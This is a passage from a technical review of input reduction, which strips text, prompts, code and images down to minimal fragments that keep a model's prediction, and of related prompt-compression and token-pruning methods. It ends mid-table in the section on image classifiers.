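The SNLI figures also suggest that the fragments keep some useful information. If workers had guessed without using them, they would have chosen each label at the same rate whatever the right answer was, and the three accuracies would add up to about 100%. They add up to 208% for the original hypotheses and 141% for the reduced ones. "Nonsensical" is therefore a little too strong for SNLI, although workers lost most of the information they needed.

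### Overconfidence

Feng and colleagues' first explanation for the model's high confidence on these inputs is that neural networks are overconfident, especially on inputs unlike their training data. Training rewards a model for giving high probability to the right label of a real sentence, but doesn't penalise high probability on a fragment, because the training data contains hardly any fragments.

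One version of this explanation is that the model overfits. Late in training, a model can keep lowering its loss by making its probabilities more extreme, without getting more answers right. If this were the cause, a model saved early in training should be harder to fool. Feng and colleagues tested this by reducing questions with versions of the DrQA model saved after each pass through the training data. The early versions gave similar results, so overfitting late in training can't be the main cause.

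Another explanation is poor calibration, meaning that a model's confidence doesn't match how often it is right. Gupta, Kvernadze and Srikumar (2021), in *BERT & Family Eat Word Salad*, tested this on transformers, which Feng and colleagues had not used. They scored words by gradient times input and deleted the lowest-scored half at once. A RoBERTa model kept its label for 69.4% of the pairs in MNLI, a data set similar to SNLI, and for 82.5% of film reviews, with three other data sets in between. Crowd workers judged 86% of the shortened sentences incomprehensible, compared with 8% of the originals. Sorting the words alphabetically instead left 79% to 88% of labels unchanged.

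They then trained or adjusted the MNLI model with three standard calibration methods. One of them, focal loss, reduced the calibration error from 0.11 to 0.05. But after edits based on gradient scores, the ordinary model kept 60.7% of its labels, and the calibrated ones kept between 59.2% and 60.3%. Better calibration on ordinary sentences therefore had almost no effect on how often the model kept its label. The test only counted labels, though, so it doesn't show whether the calibrated models were less sure of them.

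Temperature scaling, one of the three methods, could hardly have changed this result. It divides all the raw scores by the same number before the softmax, which brings the probabilities closer together but keeps them in the same order. The top label therefore doesn't change, and a fragment that passed the check in step 4 will still pass it.

Overconfidence can explain why a model answers the reduced question "did" with a confidence of 0.91 instead of 0.3, but not why it gives the same answer as before, since even a well-calibrated model would rank some answer first. Either the remaining word favours that answer, or the model would have chosen it with no question at all. One can separate these cases by deleting the last word too and running the model on an empty question. If the answer doesn't change, the model didn't need that word to choose it.

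### Shifting heatmaps

Leave-one-out highlights sensible words in a full sentence, but input reduction ends with nonsense. Feng and colleagues attribute this difference to second-order sensitivity, meaning that removing a word that barely affects the prediction can still change the whole heatmap of word importance.

One example is the question "What company won free advertisement due to QuickBooks?", about a contest in which a coffee company won a free advertisement from QuickBooks. Leave-one-out ranks "advertisement" as the most important word and "QuickBooks" as the least. After "QuickBooks" is removed, "advertisement" becomes the least important word and is removed next. Further removals eventually reduce the question to "What".

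The second derivatives of the model describe how this happens. Let $s_j$ be the gradient-times-input score of word $j$, and let $H_{ji}$ be the matrix of second derivatives of $f$ with respect to the embeddings of words $j$ and $i$. Moving the embedding of word $i$ to zero changes the score of word $j$ by approximately

$$\Delta s_j \approx -\,\mathbf{e}_j^{\top} H_{ji}\, \mathbf{e}_i$$

The score of word $i$ doesn't appear in this expression, so $s_i$ can be close to zero while $\Delta s_j$ is large. For a model that adds up independent contributions from its words, $H_{ji}$ is zero and the heatmap never shifts. The simplest case where the heatmap does shift is when two words carry the same evidence, as in the earlier redundancy example.

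If a model combines words non-linearly, an accurate heatmap has to change when a word is removed, so a shift is not in itself a defect. It is a mistake, though, to read the full sentence's heatmap as a list of the words that would produce the same prediction on their own.

Feng and colleagues did not measure how often heatmaps shift or by how much, so this explanation rests mainly on examples. The "Broncos" question does not require it, because the crucial word had the lowest score before anything was deleted. Gupta and colleagues used a single ranking to choose all their deletions, so later shifts could not have affected which words were removed, and most labels still stayed the same. Shifts may explain how some reductions shrink from half a sentence to one word, but a crucial word can have little effect on a prediction without them.

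### Training a model to be unsure of fragments

If the trouble is that training never teaches a model to be uncertain, one can add that lesson. Feng and colleagues ran input reduction on all the training examples and collected the shortest remainders as a set $U$. They then trained the existing models further to maximise

$$\sum_{(\mathbf{x}, y)} \log f(y \mid \mathbf{x}) \;+\; \lambda \sum_{\mathbf{u} \in U} \mathbb{H}\big(f(\cdot \mid \mathbf{u})\big)$$

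The first sum is the usual training objective on complete examples. In the second, $\mathbb{H}$ is entropy, which is highest when the model spreads its probability evenly over all labels, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the entropy term. They set $\lambda$ to 0.001 for SQuAD and SNLI and 0.0001 for VQA, and alternated between two batches of complete examples and two batches of fragments.

| Task | Reduced length before | Reduced length after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
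|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 2.27 | 4.97 | 77.41 | 78.03 |
| SNLI | 1.50 | 2.20 | 85.71 | 85.72 |
| VQA | 2.30 | 2.87 | 61.61 | 61.54 |

Accuracy on complete examples hardly changed, but input reduction now stopped earlier. The Tesla question now shrank to "spend Astor money on?" instead of "did", and confidence on the reduced question was 0.52 instead of 0.91. The hypothesis about dancing shrank to "two man dancing", which does contradict a premise about a man and a woman.

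People's scores also rose with the new fragments, from 31.72 to 51.61 on SQuAD and from 40.60 to 51.85 on VQA. The gains on SNLI were small, and accuracy on the neutral pairs fell from 52.66 to 50.50. Longer fragments should be easier to understand anyway, so the comparison with random deletions of the same length is more informative. Workers preferred the reduced version to the random one 62.75% of the time on SQuAD, up from 53.70%. The preference also grew for all three SNLI labels, though only to an even split for entailment, and it barely changed on VQA.

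As a control, Feng and colleagues trained models on randomly shortened inputs of the same lengths, which did not lengthen the reduced inputs or improve accuracy. If the models were overconfident only because they lacked experience with short, ungrammatical text, random fragments should have helped. Instead, the models apparently had to become less sure of the particular words that input reduction leaves behind. This suggests that those words carry a signal the models had learned, and that the extra training weakened it.

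Gupta and colleagues tried the same kind of training on RoBERTa, using sentences ruined by scrambling, removing words and other changes as the fragments. The share of ruined sentences that kept their original label fell to 35% on average, but accuracy on ordinary sentences dropped by more than one percentage point in some cases. Adding a label for invalid input worked somewhat better. The model then recognised between 95% and almost 100% of the ruined sentences, depending on the data set. Its accuracy on ordinary MNLI pairs was 85.4%, compared with 87.3% for the original model.

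### Essays and arithmetic

A classifier may be right to keep the same label after words are removed from a sentence, since a film review missing half its words can still be recognisably negative. Essay scoring gives a clearer test, because removing words throughout an essay makes it worse and should lower its mark.

Singla, Parekh and colleagues (2021), in *Automatic Essay Scoring Systems Are Both Overstable And Oversensitive*, deleted words from school essays in order of their integrated-gradients scores, lowest first. They had no label to preserve, so they measured how well the marks agreed with those of human raters. A BERT-based scorer kept at least 95% of its original agreement after a quarter of the words were removed. For a scorer based on a memory network, removing 40% of the words changed the score by less than 1%. Singla and colleagues contrast this with earlier work, in which deleting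 a similar number of words lowered the same model's scores by 20%. The ranking therefore seems good at finding words that have little effect on this scorer.

Removing a quarter of an essay's words is a much milder reduction than cutting a question to one word, and some of the shortened text is still readable. After a 40% cut, one essay still contained the sentence "In the end patience rewards better than impatience." Even so, the result is stronger evidence of a fault in the model than most of the SNLI examples, because removing the words changes the correct output but not the model's.

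Newcomb and Kalita (2022), in *Explaining Math Word Problem Solvers*, applied the procedure to a recurrent network that turns short arithmetic problems into equations. They scored words by leave-one-out and removed them until the network's equation was wrong. For problems the network could solve before any words were removed, they had removed a mean of 62.3% and a median of 68.1% of the words by that point.

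In one of their examples, which uses placeholders for the numbers, Emily collects number0 cards, her father gives her number1 more, Bruce has number2 apples, and the question is how many cards Emily has. The network still added the first two numbers, with a confidence of 0.995, when the text was reduced to "number0 . number1 . Bruce number2 apples ." Removing "Bruce" as well made it fail. No person could reconstruct the problem from the remaining words, but they do mark the third number as belonging to someone else, which a solver has to know to leave it out.

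Newcomb and Kalita also warn that their model gives nearly every answer a confidence close to 1, even when the answer is wrong. Its confidence in Emily's problem was 0.999997 at the start and 0.999993 after eleven deletions, so differences of a few millionths decided the order of deletion. That order may be close to arbitrary for the early deletions. The deletions can still show that the model doesn't need most of the words, because each one must leave the answer unchanged.

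### Reduced inputs as explanations

The work described so far treats a short remainder as evidence of a flaw in the model. In *Adapt or Get Left Behind*, Rietzler, Stabinger and colleagues (2019) used reduced inputs to explain what a model relies on, which Feng and colleagues warn against. They reduced the inputs to BERT-based models that classify the sentiment towards one thing mentioned in a review, such as a restaurant's staff. They scored words by leave-one-out and never deleted the words that name that thing.

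One reviewer wrote that the staff "should be a bit more friendly". Plain BERT wrongly labelled this positive, and its reduced input kept "friendly". A version further trained on restaurant reviews labelled it negative, and its reduced input kept "should". Another review describes an excellent sauce "with dabs of real mozzarella". The correct sentiment towards the mozzarella is neutral, but all the models labelled it positive, and all their reduced inputs kept "excellent". In both cases the reduced input suggests a specific cause for the error. In the second, it also suggests a remedy, adding training examples that praise one thing and only mention another.

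Rietzler and colleagues accept that the method depends on meaningful confidence values for inputs the model has never seen. They say the values worked well enough for their examples. But they chose the examples and judged the explanations themselves, and did not test whether the explanations helped anyone predict what the models would do with other sentences.

There are still reasons to expect more sensible remainders here than on SQuAD. A single word such as "excellent" often settles the sentiment of a short review, while no single word can stand for a question. Protecting the name of the thing being judged also prevents the kind of deletion that ruined the "Broncos" question. These can't be the only factors, because Feng and colleagues report results similar to their main ones on ordinary sentiment analysis. But whether a one-word remainder is absurd depends heavily on how much of the text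 a person would need to do the same task.

Haraguchi, Shirai and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Highly Influential Shortcut Reasoning*, treat the remainder as a hypothesis and test it on other texts. They rank the tokens once by integrated gradients, then replace them one by one with a mask token, lowest first, until the label changes. The last remainder before the change becomes a candidate rule, such as "not" in the hypothesis leading to the label "contradiction". A rule counts as a shortcut if it passes three tests:

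- The model gives the predicted label to more than half of the texts in a different data set that contain those words.
- On the original data set, the model is usually right when it gives that label to texts containing the words.
- On the different data set, the model does worse on texts with the words than on the data set as a whole.

Haraguchi and colleagues applied this to RoBERTa models, reducing 1,000 randomly chosen examples. The rule for "not" passed all three tests. The model was right 94.5% of the time when it followed the rule on MNLI, but on a harder data set its F1 score was 55.6 points lower for texts with "not" in the hypothesis than overall. The search also found rules they had not seen in earlier work, such as "soon" leading to "neutral". For sentiment, "worst" led to "negative" even in product reviews with mixed opinions.

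This seems the most useful way to read a reduced input, because it relies on evidence from many texts instead of on how plausible one fragment looks. It shares a weakness with the original procedure. If the label never changes, the method outputs the last token left, and the rule then attributes to that token what may be only the model's default label. Haraguchi and colleagues acknowledge that some of the extracted rules may not be genuine for this reason.

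### The model, the ranking or the data set

If the gradients rank words poorly, reduction could delete useful words early and leave useless ones behind, so the remaining text could look strange even if the model is sound. *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable* (Wang, Tuyls and colleagues, 2020) shows that this can happen. Deliberately misleading gradients raised the share of stop words such as "the" in reduced film reviews from 21.7% to 61.5%, while the model's predictions stayed almost the same.

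But a bad ranking can't explain why the model keeps its answer. The model classifies each fragment in a reduction, and the check in step 4 doesn't depend on how the words were chosen. If a model answers "Stanford University" to "did practice Super?", it gives that answer even if the scores used to remove the other words were random.

Work on computer code confirms that inputs can be reduced to very short remainders without gradients. Rabin, Hellendoorn and Alipour (2021), in *Understanding Neural Code Intelligence through Program Simplification*, used delta debugging, a technique for shrinking inputs that crash a program. It splits the input into parts and tries each part alone, then tries the input without each part, and moves to smaller parts when nothing works. It stops when no single remaining part can be removed without changing the prediction, which is a stronger guarantee than input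 reduction gives.

Rabin and colleagues found that they could often remove 90% or more of a program without changing a model's prediction. One model, Code2Vec, predicts the name of a function from its contents. It predicted "onCreate" for an Android function, and still did when only `d onCreate(u ve){s.onCreate();}` remained. The original had several signs that it belonged to an Android app, but a call to another function with the same name was enough for the prediction. As they removed code, the model's confidence fell from 1.0 to 0.46, rose to 0.86, and ended at 0.79.

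The procedure affects which words or symbols are left. *Extracting Label-specific Key Input Features for Neural Code Intelligence Models* describes a program that a related model labels "main".

This 2022 paper reports that deleting single characters left a fragment containing the identifier `Main`, while deleting whole tokens left one in which the argument `args` seemed to matter. The model gives both fragments the original label, so neither is the only explanation of the prediction. The words left after deletion are one set that is enough for the model to predict that label, and there may be several others.

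The SNLI results are due in large part to the data set. Feng and colleagues note that other researchers had trained models to predict SNLI labels from the hypothesis alone, which should be impossible if the label depends on how the two sentences relate. The people who wrote the hypotheses evidently left clues in their choice of words. Most of the shortcuts that Haraguchi and colleagues found on MNLI were also in the hypothesis.

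Reduced inputs also transfer between models. Feng and colleagues gave 150 reduced SNLI hypotheses, fifty for each label, to a second model with a different design. It made the same prediction as the first 81.3% of the time, compared with about a third for guessing. This suggests that both models had learned the same clues from the training data, since a quirk of one network's weights would probably not transfer so well. Gupta and colleagues trained RoBERTa only on film reviews with the words shuffled, and it classified 91.97% of normal reviews correctly, compared with about 94% after normal training. Because a model can score this well without being trained on proper sentences, the task puts little pressure on it to learn that jumbled ones are invalid.

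Feng and colleagues mostly blame models' inability to express uncertainty, and only partly such clues. The two causes are hard to separate for SQuAD because every question in the original data set has an answer in its paragraph, so a model is never penalized for answering a question that has lost its subject. A later version, SQuAD 2.0, also requires models to deal with uncertainty, so training can correct a model that ignores "Broncos".

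## Shortening prompts to large language models

Researchers who shorten a prompt to a language model have to decide what must stay the same in the response. When they remove words from a classifier's input, they only have to keep one label fixed. A language model's response may be hundreds of tokens long, and removing a word from the prompt can change the wording of the response without changing the answer.

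Whether an unchanged answer counts as a success also depends on the reason for shortening. Feng and colleagues removed words to expose a fault, so they counted an unchanged answer as a failure when the question no longer made sense. Most people who shorten prompts count an unchanged answer as a success because they want to save computation, which providers charge for by the token.

### What counts as the same output

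The strictest rule for shortening a prompt requires the model's output to stay identical. *Evil twins are not that evil* (2024) applies this rule to passages of ordinary prose, deleting tokens for as long as the model writes the same continuation. Alfageeh, Gopinath and Alipour (2026), in *How Much Prompt Is Enough?*, had models turn programming requests into logical formulas and required the same propositions, whatever the wording. Juston, Karim and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Minimization*, used BERTScore, which measures the similarity of two texts by comparing their token embeddings.

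*FRUGALPROMPT* (Raiyan, Ishmam and colleagues, 2025) compared responses with the correct answer instead of the response to the original prompt. *CAVEWOMAN* (Adeyemi, Rossi and Dernoncourt, 2026) made both comparisons, and the results can differ widely. Removing function words from yes/no questions lowered GPT-4o's accuracy only from 81.5% to 74.1%, but a second model judged that the new and original responses implied each other in only 35.6% of cases.

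*Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) fixes a single response and scores a prompt token by the probability of that response when the token's position could hold any token in the vocabulary, so the prompt keeps its length.

The size of a change in a token's probability may not show whether the generated text changes. Suppose a model always writes the most likely token and starts its answer with "Yes", which has probability 0.51, against 0.49 for "No". Deleting a word that swaps these two probabilities lowers that of "Yes" by only 0.02 but reverses the answer, while a deletion that lowers "Yes" from 0.99 to 0.55 leaves the answer unchanged.

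### Differentiating a whole response

The generated text has no gradient, because each token is a discrete choice. The probability of a fixed response does have one. If the response $\mathbf{r}$ has $T$ tokens, its log-probability is a sum over them, and so is the gradient-times-input score of prompt token $i$:

$$\log p(\mathbf{r} \mid \mathbf{x}) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(r_t \mid \mathbf{x}, r_{<t}), \qquad s_i = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbf{e}_i \cdot \nabla_{\mathbf{e}_i} \log p(r_t \mid \mathbf{x}, r_{<t})$$

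$r_{<t}$ stands for the response tokens before $r_t$. One backward pass from the total gives $s_i$ for every prompt token. Finding which prompt token affects which response token requires differentiating each of the $T$ terms separately.

A prompt token that matters can still have a total near zero, because its scores for different response tokens can cancel. If a prompt word scores +0.3 for one response token and −0.3 for another, the sum is zero, while the sum of absolute values is 0.6. Dividing by $T$ doesn't change the ranking. Many of the terms will be close to zero because each one is conditioned on the earlier response tokens. Once "Colorado" appears in the answer about Tesla, "Springs" is likely whatever the question was, so most of the question's influence should appear at the first token.

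Computing $s_i$ requires the response, so the model must first read the full prompt and answer it. This nearly defeats the purpose of shortening a prompt to save computation, though it is not a problem when looking for a fault. The ranking could still reduce computation when the same instructions precede thousands of requests, if scores from a few responses hold for the rest.

### Scoring the prompt with a smaller model

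Raiyan and colleagues avoid this by scoring the prompt with a 110-million-parameter BERT encoder suited to the task. They keep the highest-scored tokens in their original order and send only those to the large model. In their example, "The movie was good, and I liked it very much" becomes "movie good liked much".

The two scoring methods, GlobEnc and DecompX, are attribution methods that don't use gradients. GlobEnc estimates how much of each token's vector passes through attention, LayerNorm and residual connections, and combines the estimates across layers. DecompX splits the vectors at each layer into the parts that come from each input token and follows those parts to the label's score, so a token can count for or against a label.

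They tested five models on 1,000 examples from each of four data sets. When they removed the 20% of tokens ranked lowest by GlobEnc, accuracy on film reviews fell by less than one percentage point on every model, and accuracy on commonsense questions fell by 0.1 to 2.6 points. For news summaries, word overlap with the reference summary fell by less than 4% on four models but by 38% on GPT-3.5. Performance dropped most on arithmetic word problems, where the share solved fell by 24 to 29 points with GlobEnc and by 10 to 13 points with DecompX.

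Their control experiments are more informative than these averages. They also kept a random 80% of the tokens, or the lowest-scored 80%. These are the percentages that o3-mini got right:

| Tokens kept | Reviews, GlobEnc | Reviews, DecompX | Arithmetic, GlobEnc | Arithmetic, DecompX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 95.7 | 95.7 | 96.1 | 96.1 |
| Highest-scored 80% | 95.6 | 84.2 | 72.4 | 85.0 |
| Random 80% | 95.1 | 94.2 | 37.3 | 38.1 |
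| Lowest-scored 80% | 91.4 | 85.7 | 4.0 | 4.5 |

On film reviews, GlobEnc's ranking did barely better than random selection, so the good result comes mostly from how repetitive the reviews are. DecompX did ten points worse than random selection, possibly because its scores are signed. If it scores every token for one fixed label, such as "positive", praise ranks at the top and complaints at the bottom, so cutting either end biases the review. The table fits this explanation, since both ends do worse than a random selection, but Raiyan and colleagues did not test it.

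The ranking matters a great deal on arithmetic problems, which are fragile because losing any one of a few essential tokens can make them unsolvable. Suppose each problem has four such tokens. A random 80% of the tokens includes all four with probability $0.8^4$, or 41%, so a model that solves 96.1% of full problems should solve about 39%. The predictions fall to 12% when 60% of the tokens remain and 6% when half remain. In the random runs listed under GlobEnc, o3-mini solved 37%, 10% and 6% at these three lengths.

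Raiyan and colleagues explain the pattern with an upper bound on the harm from deleting a set $D$ of $q$ tokens:

$$\text{added loss} \;\le\; C \sum_{i \in D} s_i + \frac{\gamma}{2}\, q(q-1)$$

They assume that deleting token $i$ alone adds at most $C s_i$ to the loss, where $s_i$ is now the token's attribution score, and that each pair of deleted tokens adds at most $\gamma$ more than the two would separately. Deleting $q$ tokens therefore adds at most $C \sum s_i + \gamma q(q-1)/2$, where the sum is over the deleted tokens. A better ranking can shrink only the first term. The second grows with the number of pairs, which rises from 190 for 20 deletions to 1,225 for 50.

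The bound is a weak guide in practice because, as the researchers acknowledge, they did not estimate $C$ or $\gamma$. The scores also apply to BERT, while the harm occurs in another model. The four-token calculation reproduces most of the arithmetic results without any growth in interactions.

### Image tokens: attention and gradients

An image usually becomes far more tokens than the question about it, so vision-language models gain more from dropping some. *Attention Debiasing for Token Pruning in Vision Language Models* (2025) describes attention-based ranking as the dominant approach. One method it tests, FastV, sorts image tokens at an early layer by the attention they receive from the output token. *E2S-Pruner* (2026) gives a typical score for image token $n$ in one attention head:

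$$a_n = \frac{1}{N_T} \sum_{t} \frac{Q_t \cdot K_n}{\sqrt{d}}$$

$Q_t$ is the query vector of text token $t$, $K_n$ is the image token's key vector, $d$ is their dimension, and $N_T$ is the number of text tokens. Pruning methods usually average such scores over heads and layers. The forward pass already computes these products, so the ranking needs no backward pass. The term *saliency* can mislead because it often means attention in this field, as in *SCOPE* (2025). *PIS* (2025) also uses attention scores to shorten text prompts.

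Attention doesn't reliably show which image tokens matter. *LearnPruner* (2026) reports that image tokens later in the sequence tend to receive more attention inside the language model, especially from other image tokens. *GreedyPrune* (2025) compares ranking image tokens by attention with ranking them by cosine similarity to the last text token, deleting the top 20% in each case. Accuracy fell more with the similarity ranking, so attention had apparently missed some important tokens.

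*ZOO-Prune* (2025) ranks image tokens by gradient norm, which it estimates without a backward pass. It adds random noise at the small projection layer between the image encoder and the language model, and estimates each token's gradient norm from the resulting change. On nine benchmarks with LLaVA-NeXT-7B, it outperformed an attention-based method and one that picks a diverse set of tokens. But *ZOO-Prune* also selects for diversity, so the comparison doesn't isolate the gradient's contribution. Unlike gradient times input, the gradient norm also doesn't estimate the effect of removing a token.

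AdapLeR, the 2022 method for speeding up BERT classifiers, compared gradients with attention more directly. Modarressi and colleagues trained BERT on only the most important tokens of each text, keeping as many as human annotators had marked as evidence. On film reviews, accuracy was 93.3% with the full text, 92.3% with tokens chosen by gradient-based saliency, and 78.5% and 70.3% with tokens chosen by two versions of attention. On a reading comprehension task, saliency scored 66.4% and the better version of attention 63.7%. Because they retrained the model on the shortened texts, the results show which tokens are useful for the task, not which ones an existing model relies on.

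AdapLeR also addresses the computation required by the backward pass. It computes saliency during training and trains a small predictor at each layer to imitate it. At inference, each predictor gives the $n$ tokens at its layer scores that add up to 1. The model drops any token that scores below $\eta/n$, where $\eta$ is a learned number between 0 and 1, so it keeps every token when the scores are equal. During training, the model masks low-scoring tokens gradually because abrupt deletion is not differentiable.

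AdapLeR's reduction in computation depended on the task. It cut arithmetic operations by a factor of 22 when sorting encyclopedia entries by subject, and accuracy fell only from 99.3% to 98.9%. On MNLI, where the model has to relate two sentences, it cut them by a factor of 1.4 and accuracy fell from 84.2% to 82.9%.

### Deleting by part of speech

Adeyemi and colleagues shorten prompts by labeling each word's part of speech with a program and deleting words according to a fixed rule. The method doesn't score tokens, so it uses neither gradients nor any other attribution method. The mildest level of deletion removes determiners, prepositions, conjunctions, particles, "to" and modal verbs. The next level keeps only nouns, verbs and numbers, and the one after that keeps only nouns and numbers. The last level keeps the first 15 tokens of what remains.

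On arithmetic word problems, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 89.8% with the full text to 74.4%, 22.1%, 5.8% and 0.4% at the four levels of shortening. The model that the paper calls GPT-5.4 fell from 90.8% to 82.8%, 41.5%, 18.9% and 1.1%. These models clearly need more than keywords, but the figures exaggerate the loss of understanding because the limit on response length also fell, from 400 tokens for the full question to 200 at the keyword level and 20 at the last. On yes/no questions, GPT-4o scored 5.7% with nouns and numbers alone, while guessing would give about 50%, so most of its responses probably contained no answer that the scoring program could read.

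Some baselines are also unreliable. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved only 22.4% of the full arithmetic problems in this experiment, but 95.1% when told to reason step by step in another part of the study.

The mildest level saved little or no money. It removed about 15 input tokens per question on average, but most models then wrote longer responses, and output tokens cost several times as much as input tokens. GPT-5.4 wrote 18 more tokens per question. At the listed prices, a million questions would save about $19 on input but add $180 on output, raising its total cost per question by 15%. Of the four commercial models, only GPT-4o had a lower total cost, by 2.6%. Raiyan and colleagues counted only the price of input tokens, so their savings may also shrink once output tokens are included.

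### Searching for the shortest prompt

A search can test each deletion on the model, whereas a fixed rule treats every prompt alike. The search needs many queries but no access to the model's weights. Alfageeh and colleagues did this with delta debugging, the procedure that Rabin and colleagues had used on computer programs. They shortened a 1,749-character few-shot prompt (one with worked examples) that showed how to turn requests for Python functions into numbered conditions and a logical formula. A shorter version passed only if the model produced the original formulas for two test inquiries, and again on a repeat run.

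Across six models, each run at two sampling temperatures (which control how random the output is), the search removed an average of 65.3% of the characters. The reduction ranged from 38.4% for Mistral-Small-24B to 87.3% for Llama-3.3-70B, whose shortened prompt had only 223 characters. Notes on how one example related to the previous one lost 72.6% of their characters, while labels such as "P1" lost 42.6%. The logical structure, which Alfageeh and colleagues conclude survives, was cut less than the rest, but the formulas in the examples still lost about half their characters.

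Larger models generally needed less of the prompt. In a linear fit, the share of the prompt removed rises by 4.3 percentage points for every 10 billion parameters, but the fit uses six models and explains only 54% of the variation. Model family explains 91%, but each model counts as its own family, so this mainly reflects how similar each model's results were at the two temperatures.

The shortened prompts also depend on the model that produced them. Alfageeh and colleagues gave each prompt to the other five models. At temperature zero, 22 of the 30 combinations produced output in the expected form, with an average accuracy of 78.1%. The prompt found with Qwen-2.5-32B did not work on any other model, and the other models averaged below 50% accuracy with the very short prompt from Llama-3.3-70B. Prompts that kept more text usually transferred better. The study uses one prompt and two inquiries,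 so the percentages may not hold for other tasks.

Juston and colleagues also use repeated queries, but they have a language model rewrite the prompt instead of deleting tokens from it. They started with 60 machine-written prompts averaging 128 words. Their best search kept a population of candidates and rewrote the most promising ones. With Llama-3.1-8B, it reduced prompts to 4% of their length, or about five words, with an average BERTScore of 0.89 between the new and original responses. With Qwen-2.5-32B, it reduced them to only 19%, with a BERTScore of 0.90.

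A BERTScore of 0.89 makes it hard to tell how much of the original response was preserved, because even loosely related English texts tend to score high. The search also weighted length and similarity equally, so shortening a prompt from 19% to 4% of its original length would improve the overall score as long as BERTScore fell by less than 0.15. The smaller model allowed shorter prompts here, the reverse of what Alfageeh and colleagues found, but two models from different families are too few to show an effect of size.

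### Redundant text or unreadable remnants

Much of this success can be explained without assuming a flaw in the models. A film review with a fifth of its tokens removed is still clearly positive or negative, and a person could answer most questions without their articles and prepositions. When deletion removes something essential, as in the arithmetic problems, accuracy drops sharply. By contrast, Feng and colleagues' models kept their answers even after the subject of the question was removed.

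But a fixed rule or a 20% cut is a much weaker test than input reduction, which searches each input for the particular deletions that leave the model's answer unchanged. A model could fail on most keyword-only questions even if nearly every question contains some absurd fragment that produces the original answer. Experiments that search prompt by prompt are closer to the 2018 work in both method and results. *Evil twins are not that evil* reports that more than 99.5% of ordinary text prompts could lose tokens without any change in the continuation. On average, 23.8 of 39 tokens could be removed, and 95% of the prompts lost some of their last ten tokens. The last token was usually essential, and the remaining text generally still led smoothly into the continuation.

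That leaves about 15 tokens, compared with one or two words in 2018. But the tasks differ, since continuing a passage depends heavily on its last few words, and a model can do it properly without the earlier ones. The Qwen-2.5-32B prompt that worked on no other model is more likely to be a true remnant, because other capable models should have been able to use what was left if the search had removed only redundant text.

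The human half of the original experiment, in which people try to answer from the shortened text, is missing. Generative models also need a different scoring rule from classifiers. If a question is reduced to "did", a good model should ask what the user wants to know. Raiyan et al. and Adeyemi et al. use accuracy scores that would count that reply as an error.

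## Reducing images to a few pixels

To remove part of a photograph, researchers have to choose a replacement function, which sets the values that replace the removed pixels. They usually use a single colour. The search for what to remove is much larger than for text, since a short question has about ten words and a photograph can have tens of thousands of pixels.

### Sufficient input subsets

Input reduction stops when the model's label changes. *What made you do this?* (2018) sets a stricter condition, based on confidence. Let $\mathbf{x}_S$ be an image in which only the pixels in the set $S$ keep their values, and let $\tau$ be a chosen threshold. Then $S$ is a sufficient input subset if it is minimal and

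$$f(\mathbf{x}_S) \geq \tau$$

The method applies only to images that the model already classifies with a confidence of at least $\tau$. It fills the other pixels with their average over the dataset, on the assumption that an average value tells the model very little. The search for a subset, called backward selection, has four steps:

1. Mask each remaining pixel on its own and run the model.
2. Permanently mask the pixel whose removal leaves the confidence highest.
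3. Repeat until every pixel is masked.
4. Restore the pixels in reverse order, last removed first, until the confidence reaches $\tau$.

Steps 1 and 2 compute leave-one-out importance again after every removal. Unlike input reduction, backward selection continues when the confidence drops. If the confidence falls below $\tau$ with 300 pixels left but recovers with 40 left, backward selection finds those 40 pixels.

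Removing any single pixel from the result takes the confidence below $\tau$, because step 2 always chose the least harmful removal and in step 4 even that removal lowered the confidence too far. Delta debugging gives the same guarantee for computer programs. Neither method is guaranteed to find the smallest possible subset, because each follows only one sequence of removals.

One can also repeat the search on the pixels outside the first subset until the remaining pixels no longer reach the threshold. This gives several non-overlapping subsets, each sufficient for the same prediction.

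### Ordering pixels by the gradient of a mask

Backward selection on an image of $p$ pixels takes $p$ forward passes for the first removal, $p - 1$ for the second, and so on, for a total of $p(p+1)/2$. A 32 by 32 pixel image from the standard dataset CIFAR-10 needs 524,800 forward passes, which take 30 to 60 seconds. Photographs from the ImageNet dataset have 299 by 299 pixels when prepared for the classifier Inception v3, so each needs about 4 billion forward passes. Even at the same speed per pass, one photograph would take roughly three to five days.

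Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, made the search practical with a method called Batched Gradient SIS. They represent the removed pixels by a mask $M$, which is 0 where a pixel is kept and 1 where it is removed, so that the model sees $\mathbf{x} \odot (1 - M)$, the image multiplied pixel by pixel by $1 - M$. The method then works as follows:

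1. Set $M$ to 0 everywhere.
2. Compute the gradient $\nabla_M f(\mathbf{x} \odot (1 - M))$ with one forward and one backward pass.
3. Mask the $k$ remaining pixels with the highest values in this gradient.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until every pixel is masked, recording the order of the blocks.
5. Restore the blocks, last removed first, until the confidence reaches $\tau$.

The chain rule shows what the gradient in step 2 measures. If $\tilde{\mathbf{x}}$ is the masked image and $c$ runs over the three colour channels, then

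$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial M_i} = -\sum_c x_{ic}\, \frac{\partial f}{\partial \tilde{x}_{ic}}$$

The mask gradient is the negative of gradient times input, so masking the pixels where it is highest removes those with the lowest signed scores, as input reduction does with words. The zero baseline is easier to justify here than for word embeddings, because Carter and colleagues normalise their images so that zero is the average pixel value.

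The method takes about $p/k$ gradient evaluations. With $k = 100$, that is 895 for an ImageNet photograph, instead of 4 billion forward passes. Most of the reduction comes from scoring every pixel at once, and removing 100 pixels per step lowers the count by another factor of 100. Ten GPUs processed a batch of 32 photographs in one to two minutes.

Removing pixels in blocks introduces an error beyond those of the first-order approximation. Each of the 100 scores assumes that the other 99 pixels stay, but neighbouring pixels often carry the same information. A whole patch could therefore score low and be removed in one step even though the model needs some of it. Step 5 limits the effect of this error by running the model on the restored pixels and accepting them only if the confidence reaches the threshold. The result is always sufficient, however poor the ordering, but it may be larger than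 the one an exhaustive search would find, and there is no longer a guarantee that every pixel is necessary.

### What models and people could classify

Carter and colleagues ran the exhaustive search on three convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10. Such networks slide small filters across an image. For a confidence of 99%, the average subset contained between 2.2% and 2.5% of the image, or 22 to 26 pixels. The researchers then kept the last 5% of the pixels in every test image, which is 51 pixels, and filled the rest with zeros. These are the percentages that each network classified correctly:

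| Network | Full images | Selected 5% | Random 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 92.52 | 92.48 | 9.98 |
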